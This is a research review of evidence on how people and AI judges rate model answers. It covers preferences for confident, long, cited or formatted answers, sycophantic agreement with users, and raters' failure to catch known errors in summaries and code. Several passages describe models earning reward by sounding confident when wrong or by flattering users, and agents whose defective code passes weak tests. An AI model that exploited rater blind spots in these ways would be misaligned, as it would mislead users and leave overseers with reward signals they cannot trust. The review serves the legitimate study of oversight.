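Raters can reasonably prefer a correct answer of 100 words to a correct one of 50 if the extra words contain useful advice. But the crowdworkers also rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, an expected score of 58%. In the same comparison, the experts favored the short correct answers by 137 points, an expected score of 69%. The crowdworkers also penalized bad grammar ten points more than major errors, but that difference is barely distinguishable from a tie.

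The crowdworkers were also very inconsistent, and their agreement with the experts was little better than chance (kappa 0.08). Random choices pull all ratings towards the starting value of 1000, so carelessness can explain why the ratings are so close together, but it should not put the longer wrong answers ahead. The expert ratings are imprecise too, because they come from only 200 comparisons.

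The votes on Chatbot Arena left unclear whether people miss small errors or see them and do not mind. Wu and Aji's results help with this question. When the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct ones scored 963. People who had noticed the errors would have scored those answers clearly lower, so most of these crowdworkers probably missed them, and asking for a separate accuracy rating did little to help.

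### Expressed doubt

Models can also appear confident by expressing no doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities along with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". The answer itself was missing, so participants had only the wording to go by when they decided whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They relied on the model nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

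A later experiment with newer models found a weaker effect. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, using phrases from GPT-4o. Participants relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on wording that expressed doubt in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more routine in Japanese.

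Zhou and colleagues also examined the human comparisons used to train an open-source reward model, since people may rely on an answer without preferring it. Words of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, people preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text, so the data show a dislike of doubt but no preference for certainty. These comparisons did not isolate the effect of wording, so the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

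The reward model's scores differed much more clearly with phrasing. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, each answered with only an opening phrase. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Only the wording differed, so the reward model appears to have learned a penalty for doubt itself. However, half-finished replies are unusual inputs, and the penalty could differ in size for complete answers.

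Confident wording can also affect AI systems that judge text. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed research papers very differently depending on whether they were worded confidently or tentatively. Human reactions seem to vary more. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* reports that an authoritative tone made an answer less likely to be chosen in one of three preference datasets. In an accompanying experiment, people's preference for an authoritative tone varied with their personality, but the experiment had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence.

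### References and formatting

References can raise trust in an answer even when nobody checks them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines, and randomly varied what appeared alongside the text. Adding references raised trust on average, though the effect was statistically clear for only three of the nine topics. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones.

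Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed how confident the system was in each passage. Marking the least certain passages in orange lowered trust, as it should. Trust fell less when the display also marked highly certain passages in green. A company that tunes its product for trust would therefore have a reason to show references of any quality and hide uncertainty.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask their own questions and attached zero, one or five links to each answer. Some participants received links from a web search on the answer, and others received links drawn at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without them, and five links raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust, though less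 than relevant ones.

That last result differs from Li and Aral's, where validity made no difference. A likely reason is that participants in the smaller study could see a link's address by hovering over it, and an address taken from an unrelated question often shows that the link is irrelevant. Even so, people checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but this does not show that checking lowers trust, since people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt.

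There is much less experimental evidence on how people react to formatting. Recorded votes still show a link between formatting and winning. Most recently, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was the formatting feature most strongly associated with winning on a French voting site. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared formatted and plain versions of 30 answers and chose the formatted one 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to distinguish 57% from an even split, so the study is weak evidence that people favor formatting, but it does suggest that AI judges favor it more than people do.

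*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) provides some evidence against a strong human bias. Three computer science graduates compared answers with copies that had identical main text and an added marker. Their quality ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. This is reassuring about careful raters, but the marker is easier to discount when the same text appears side by side than when a rater compares two different answers.

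### When confidence is a fair cue

It may be wrong to call all of this error, because people who know a subject often speak more confidently, and the same may be true of models. If so, a reader who cannot check an answer would be right to take its tone into account.

Zhou and colleagues' own data support the objection. They asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and say how sure they were. The models were right in 53% of their confident answers and 32% of their hedged ones. Let c and h be these two rates, and suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind, of which exactly one is right. If the two answers' errors are independent, the chance that the confident answer is the right one is

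c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + h(1 − c)],

which comes to 71%. A rater who knows nothing else should therefore choose the confident answer.

Confident wording can also be a worthless or misleading cue to accuracy. When Rathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, accuracy was about the same whether the wording was strong, moderate or weak. If only one of two answers is correct, the chance that it is the more confident one is then roughly 50%. Under Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions, about 75% of assertive answers and 88% of cautious ones were free of factual errors, so always trusting the assertive answer would be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so a current model would need its own test of whether confidence is a fair cue.

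Even an informative cue may not justify relying on an answer, because that also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, relying on an answer is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o's emphatic English answers were right 89% of the time, which is enough for a quiz but perhaps too little for a decision about medication. Participants relied on emphatic English wording only 66% of the time, so calling this overreliance seems too harsh for GPT-4o. The term fits the smaller Llama model better, since 38% of its emphatic English answers were wrong.

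Raters whose choices become training data face a stricter standard than users do. Suppose that confident answers are right in 71% of the split pairs and every rater sensibly chooses them. Then 29% of the labels are wrong, and all of these errors favor confident wording. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to give higher scores for confident tone as well as for accuracy. A language model could then earn reward by sounding sure when it is likely to be wrong, which would make confidence a weaker sign of accuracy. Raters who have the time and means to check a claim therefore make an error when they judge it by its tone instead.

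Raters can be wrong to penalize doubt even when confident answers are more likely to be correct. A wrong answer that admits uncertainty is less likely to mislead than a confident one, but a model gets no credit for that caution if raters always prefer the confident answer.

People use expressions of confidence well when these are reliable. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanation's wording matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer than when they read the model's ordinary explanations. Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that the model is probably wrong does not reveal the right option.

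In a longer version of the game about capitals, Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. When confident wording always went with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. A second group, which saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, made the correct decision 76% of the time while the wording was unreliable and only 86% once it had become reliable. A third group, which saw five doubtfully worded right answers, did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. With 25 people in each group the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that overconfident wording harms participants' decisions for longer than underconfident wording does.

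## Experiments on answers that agree with or flatter the rater

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Agreeable answers won more often in the recorded votes, but many of them agreed with users who were right. Experiments can control who is right. They can also separate raters who asked the question from raters who did not, while collections of votes mix the two. A paid annotator often judges an answer to someone else's question. If the person asking has made a mistake, the annotator gains nothing from seeing it confirmed, and will choose the wrong answer mainly because it is convincing or the subject is unfamiliar. A user who judges an answer to their own question knows better what help they wanted, but may also enjoy hearing that they are right.

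### Judging an answer to someone else's mistake

Sharma and colleagues tested outsiders' judgment with 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4 and then examined them. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, how likely each misconception was to be true, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, with higher probabilities counted as harder.

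The researchers prepared three answers to each prompt. One corrected the user without giving reasons, one corrected the user and explained why, and one agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they told a model to agree, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling).

Five crowdworkers compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction, without the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model from Claude 2's training also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time.

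The 95% figure is probably due in large part to the correction's lack of explanation, which left readers no reason to believe it. The agreeing answer argued its case in full, so the two answers differed in explanation as well as agreement. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison. Even so, it is not surprising that Claude 2's reward model did worst on claims that Claude 2 itself had rated as likely to be true. The crowdworkers' decline is more informative, because the difficulty levels did not depend on the crowdworkers' own beliefs.

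Some of that decline may come from the list of misconceptions rather than from the raters. Sharma and colleagues call the list a proof of concept and recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test. If a few of the supposed misconceptions are partly true, most are probably in the hardest levels, which contain the claims Claude 2 rated most plausible. A crowdworker who sided with the user on one of these would not be making a mistake.

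The agreeing answers also came from a model instructed to agree, and each was the best of thousands. The experiment therefore measures how well people who cannot look anything up resist a strong case for a false belief, not how often ordinary answers mislead people. This measurement becomes more relevant as models get better at making such a case.

Using more raters would help only where most of them tend to be right. If five raters each have a 70% chance of choosing the truth and err independently, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will choose it only 41% of the time.

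Sharma and colleagues also tested how well Claude 2's reward model could filter out answers that agreed with the user. They again drew 4,096 answers to each prompt from a model instructed to agree, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. Always scoring truthful answers higher would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored an agreeing answer above an available truthful one.

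### Judging an answer about oneself

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how people judge answers about their own behavior. They ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants and preregistered their analyses.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's users had judged the poster to be wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the poster's actions or one that agreed with the forum's users. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that either took their side or disapproved.

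The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
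| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the agreeable version higher on every measure. They were also more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The agreeable version reduced this willingness by about 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in people's own. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

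Friendliness does not seem to explain these results. In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no clear difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. In the experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants rated these replies higher than those labeled as AI, but both influenced them about equally.

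Annotators who put themselves in the user's place may share this preference for agreement. People who only imagined being in a conflict still rated the agreeable reply 0.64 to 0.90 points higher. The imagined and real conflicts differed in content and format, so these results don't show that imagined stakes matter more than real ones. None of these experiments compared users with outsiders directly by showing both the same answers.

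### A reward for agreement or a penalty for criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that disapproved, with no neutral version. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The higher ratings for agreeing answers could therefore be a reward for agreement, a penalty for criticism or both. This matters for training because a model can get high ratings by presenting both sides if people only penalize criticism, but will get higher ratings by taking the user's side if they also reward agreement.

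In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled. They used a second model to remove any approval from the neutral chatbot's replies. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those participants were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

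A separate experiment with 391 people, also by Ibrahim and colleagues, found a similar pattern. The agreeable chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73), but the two did not differ clearly on information. The neutral chatbot gave no approval, which may have made it seem colder than people are used to, although both chatbots had the same instructions on tone. Still, agreement itself seems to account for some of the preference.

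*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found no such reward for agreement over balance. Trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The opposing chatbot scored clearly below both others, even though participants tended to praise its reasoning. People preparing for a discussion may want something different from people seeking advice about their own lives.

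Ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable, so it also matters whether people want even more agreement than they now get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the versions. The table compares their ratings, on five-point scales, with accuracy in a separate test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer:

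| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, relative to the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version received the lowest ratings, although Naveed and Fain had instructed it to remain respectful. But the sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed each version's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

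Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured more precisely how much people want extra agreement. They had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants chatted with an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others with one instructed to help them feel confident in their initial leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already one-sided, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The share was 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

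Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although this difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they come from about 10,000 conversations, so people probably do not strongly prefer extra agreement, at least for decisions of this kind.

Novices working on a technical problem did not clearly prefer sycophancy either. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), they rated a more and a less sycophantic chatbot similarly high for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic one. However, one participant penalized a correction, rating a chatbot as unreliable because it had diagnosed overfitting, where a model matches its training data too closely, while the participant still believed the problem lay elsewhere.

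These results may mean that people mark answers down for opposing them, but don't reward agreement much beyond the level that ordinary chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level users like best. This would make sense if companies have already trained their models on users' approval.

The form of sycophancy may also matter. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports that their relationships with trust ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. An experiment that increases all three at once could find little change in approval because their effects partly cancel out.

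### When a preference for agreement is an error

Preferring a supportive answer is not always a mistake, because someone who has just argued with a friend may want comfort more than a verdict. In a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng argues that people are often sycophantic too, and that reducing sycophancy in AI could make it seem less empathetic and less usable. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right human comparison for AI depends on the role people expect it to play, such as adviser, neutral outsider, editor or assistant.

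Even a reasonable preference for support can be a bad training signal. Most people who chose the agreeable chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones seem to have known what they liked about it. But a vote records only which answer won, not whether the user wanted comfort or good advice, so a reward model trained on votes may learn to reward agreement in both cases.

Users err when they mistake agreement for an independent opinion. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

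Such agreement can be weak evidence that a user is right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong, and that half of all users are right. A user who gets agreement then has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% chance of being right, barely above the initial 50%. A user who gets disagreement has a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 33% chance. Disagreement is much more informative, but users tend to rate it lower.

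Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational user can be misled if they do not know that a chatbot favors their view. Suppose the user has seen some data, d₀, and tells the chatbot their best guess, h*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with a new example drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, d₁, that fits the guess. If users pick their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, then for any hypothesis h,

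average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

The examples follow exactly the pattern users already expected, so users as a group get no closer to the truth. But each user sees one example after another that fits their own guess and becomes more confident in it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the effects of agreement on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In one group, a chatbot gave examples that fit each person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which made the wrong rule look better. Only 8.4% of this group found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Among people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found it. Both chatbots made people more confident. The experiment shows that agreement can keep people from finding the right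 answer, but it did not test which feedback they preferred.

Agreeable advice can still be better than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also had participants make some decisions without a chatbot, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not do. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it favored the answer the user was leaning toward. Across all tasks, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted it would push them apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this convergence almost disappeared. A user who prefers an agreeable chatbot to no chatbot may therefore be right, even if a less agreeable one would help more.

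In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions, although the researchers note that the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Warning people about a chatbot's sycophancy lowers their ratings of it without clearly changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends, although the study could not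 rule out a small one. Instructions to annotators might similarly lower ratings of agreeable answers without helping annotators judge who is right. All participants used the sycophantic chatbot, so it is unclear whether a warning would lower ratings of an honest one just as much.

Errors are hardest to identify in personal matters, because there is rarely a gold label. For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues could at least rely on the forum's verdict that the person was in the wrong. They had no such verdict on participants' own conflicts, and according to an earlier version of the paper (2025), they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some of these participants may have had nothing to apologize for, in which case being less willing to apologize was not a harm.

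The evidence on longer-term effects is mixed so far. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who regularly discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

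Following a conflict to its end would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could find out whether the two people reconciled, have someone hear both sides and judge who was at fault, and ask users to rate the same answer again once they know the outcome. If users who had been at fault then lowered their ratings, their original preference would have been an error by their own standards. If they still valued the support, it would be hard to call the preference an error, but their ratings would remain a poor measure of how good the advice was.

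## Tests of whether raters notice errors that are known to be there

To measure how often raters overlook errors, rather than notice and forgive them, researchers give raters answers with known errors, don't reveal where the errors are, and count how many errors the raters find. The share they overlook is the miss rate. If raters accept or reject whole answers, this is the same as the false positive rate. The miss rate means little unless raters also judge correct answers, since someone who rejects everything will never miss an error.

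The results of these tests also depend on where the errors come from. Researchers who plant an error know what is wrong, but it may be subtler or cruder than the mistakes models make. They can also collect a model's own mistakes, but only those that somebody has already noticed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used both kinds to test contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. The bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than bugs that an earlier rater had reported. Tests with planted errors may therefore overestimate how often raters miss ordinary mistakes, and tests with previously reported errors probably underestimate it.

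### Summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labelers to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Other labelers then listed as many faults in the summary as they could, with the passage in front of them and no time limit. They were told to spend long enough to cover every possible fault at least 90% of the time, but they found the planted flaw in 27% of cases.

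The writers had tried to hide these flaws, so labelers would probably catch a larger share of a model's ordinary mistakes. But these labelers were asked only to find faults, and someone comparing two answers for overall quality may not look as hard.

Annotators also miss errors when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined a public dataset in which annotators had marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source text. The researchers had a language model suggest errors, then checked the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries that annotators had marked as consistent, 128 (26%) contained at least one error. The researchers kept only 284 as consistent, so they apparently could not settle the other 88.

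This 26% is the share of approved summaries that contained an error. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many flawed summaries the annotators caught. Any detail that the source did not support counted as an error, even a footballer's first name, so some of the 128 summaries would not have misled a reader about anything important.

### Program code

Code is useful for these tests because running it can often show whether it works. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's output is right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and about half of those shown were wrong.

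The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. They reported confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer accepts has a 59% chance of being correct (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51)).

Results varied widely between functions. For a function that listed the elements two lists have in common, 92% of programmers recognized the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognized the wrong one as wrong. The wrong assertion failed when a shared element appeared more than once in the first list. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% recognized the wrong assertion but only 18% recognized the correct one. The researchers had left out trivial assertions and ones with syntax errors, so the 49% applies to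 mistakes that look plausible.

These programmers spent an average of just over two minutes on each question. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python. Even so, they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either of two OpenAI models, ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model that the researchers had trained to write critiques. If anything, the comparison should have favored the contractors, because the people inserting bugs had instructions to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

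People can miss errors even when they work alongside a model and see its code take shape. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, a system that writes and edits code itself. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the built-in tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read, run and edit the code, or question the agent about it. The researchers followed 71 of these silent defects from the first check to the repair:

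| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, bringing the total fixed to 28 (39%). They tried to check the work in almost every case, but often their check could not have revealed the problem. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

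In five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The repair rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Repairing a defect is also harder than rating an answer, since a rater only has to notice that the answer is wrong.

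### Expert review in science

Specialists probably overlook a lot in their own fields too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first human reviewer's points about the same paper.

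The low overlap suggests that one expert's approval is weak evidence that a technical text has no problems, even when the expert has plenty of time and a professional reason to look for them. The 74% is not the share of errors that expert reviewers miss, because some of the points were suggestions and a reviewer may notice a weakness without thinking it worth mentioning. The study cannot give a miss rate, since nobody had a complete list of the errors in each paper.

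Experts may do much better than lay raters. In Wu and Aji's experiment, people with master's degrees penalized major errors far more than crowdworkers did, but the questions were general, so the result is better evidence of the effects of care and education than of specialist knowledge. The gap between specialists and lay raters could be much larger in medicine or mathematics, where people without training may be unable to spot an error.

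### Why raters miss errors

Raters sometimes miss errors because they lack the necessary knowledge. McAleese and colleagues concluded that the most important reason contractors caught fewer bugs than the models was that they made fewer comments. The next was that contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but the program checked only whether the file's path began with that name, so it would also open files in a neighboring folder called "safedir2". A reader who has never met this kind of security flaw could easily think the check was correct.

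General experience seems to help less consistently. In the study of coding agents, people who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience or expertise in Python improved people's judgments of assertions. The results may differ because skill helps mainly with devising a good test, and the people working with the agent could devise tests and run them.

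The effect of time is less clear. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Participants working with the agent spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But someone who suspects a problem will spend longer confirming and fixing it, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the error. Researchers would have to assign different time limits at random to settle this. The labelers who missed 73% of planted flaws had no time limit, so extra time is not enough by itself.

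Raters may stop looking for errors when an answer shows outward signs of quality. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that after running the example and the built-in tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Experienced developers can do the same. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, and report that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A passing test shows only that the code handles the cases tested, so relying on tests this way is sensible only if they are thorough.

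Explanations can create similar false reassurance. Kaufman and Murali added a plain-English comment to some of the assertions. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Programmers who read comments that left out part of what the assertion did were right less often than those who read exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comment.

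The evidence that writing style and citations hide errors in the same way is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. The researchers report that as the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible citations, and missed well-written errors. But both the tasks and the rating forms changed each round, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from harder material. The experiments on tone are better evidence, since annotators there marked the fewest errors in the most assertive answers.

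Some errors are very hard to see by reading. Kaufman and Murali asked another ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. The programmers did well when they could compare an assertion with the requirements one clause at a time. This reveals a missing requirement, such as a check that all the inputs are whole numbers, but not a line that appears to meet the requirement and fails on unusual input, as with the repeated element in the two lists. To find that kind of error, a person has to think of the right example and work through it, or run the code. Programmers who relied partly on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

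People may also do better once they have seen that they miss errors. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made additional checks about as often as before, but the checks were more often useful, and participants were better at recognizing the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If feedback explains much of it, companies could improve ratings cheaply by mixing answers with known errors into annotators' work and showing annotators what they missed.

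### Critiques written by AI

Another way to help is to have a model point out possible errors for the rater to check. Saunders and colleagues gave some of their labelers up to eight critiques written by a model. These labelers found many more of the planted flaws:

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
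| Share of labelers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The summaries' own writers decided which criticisms were valid, so they were not entirely impartial. By their count, AI critiques barely changed the share of criticisms that were invalid but increased their number. If 73% of criticisms were valid without AI critiques and there were 0.62 valid ones per summary, there were about 0.23 invalid ones per summary. With AI critiques, the same calculation gives about 0.39. Labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

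McAleese and colleagues similarly found that critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and more problems that did not exist. In the "safedir" example, CriticGPT caught the security flaw but exaggerated how serious the program's other issues were. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false problems than the model alone. For bugs that earlier raters had reported, other contractors preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones about 60% of the time.

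The researchers also had CriticGPT examine ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the model flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings.

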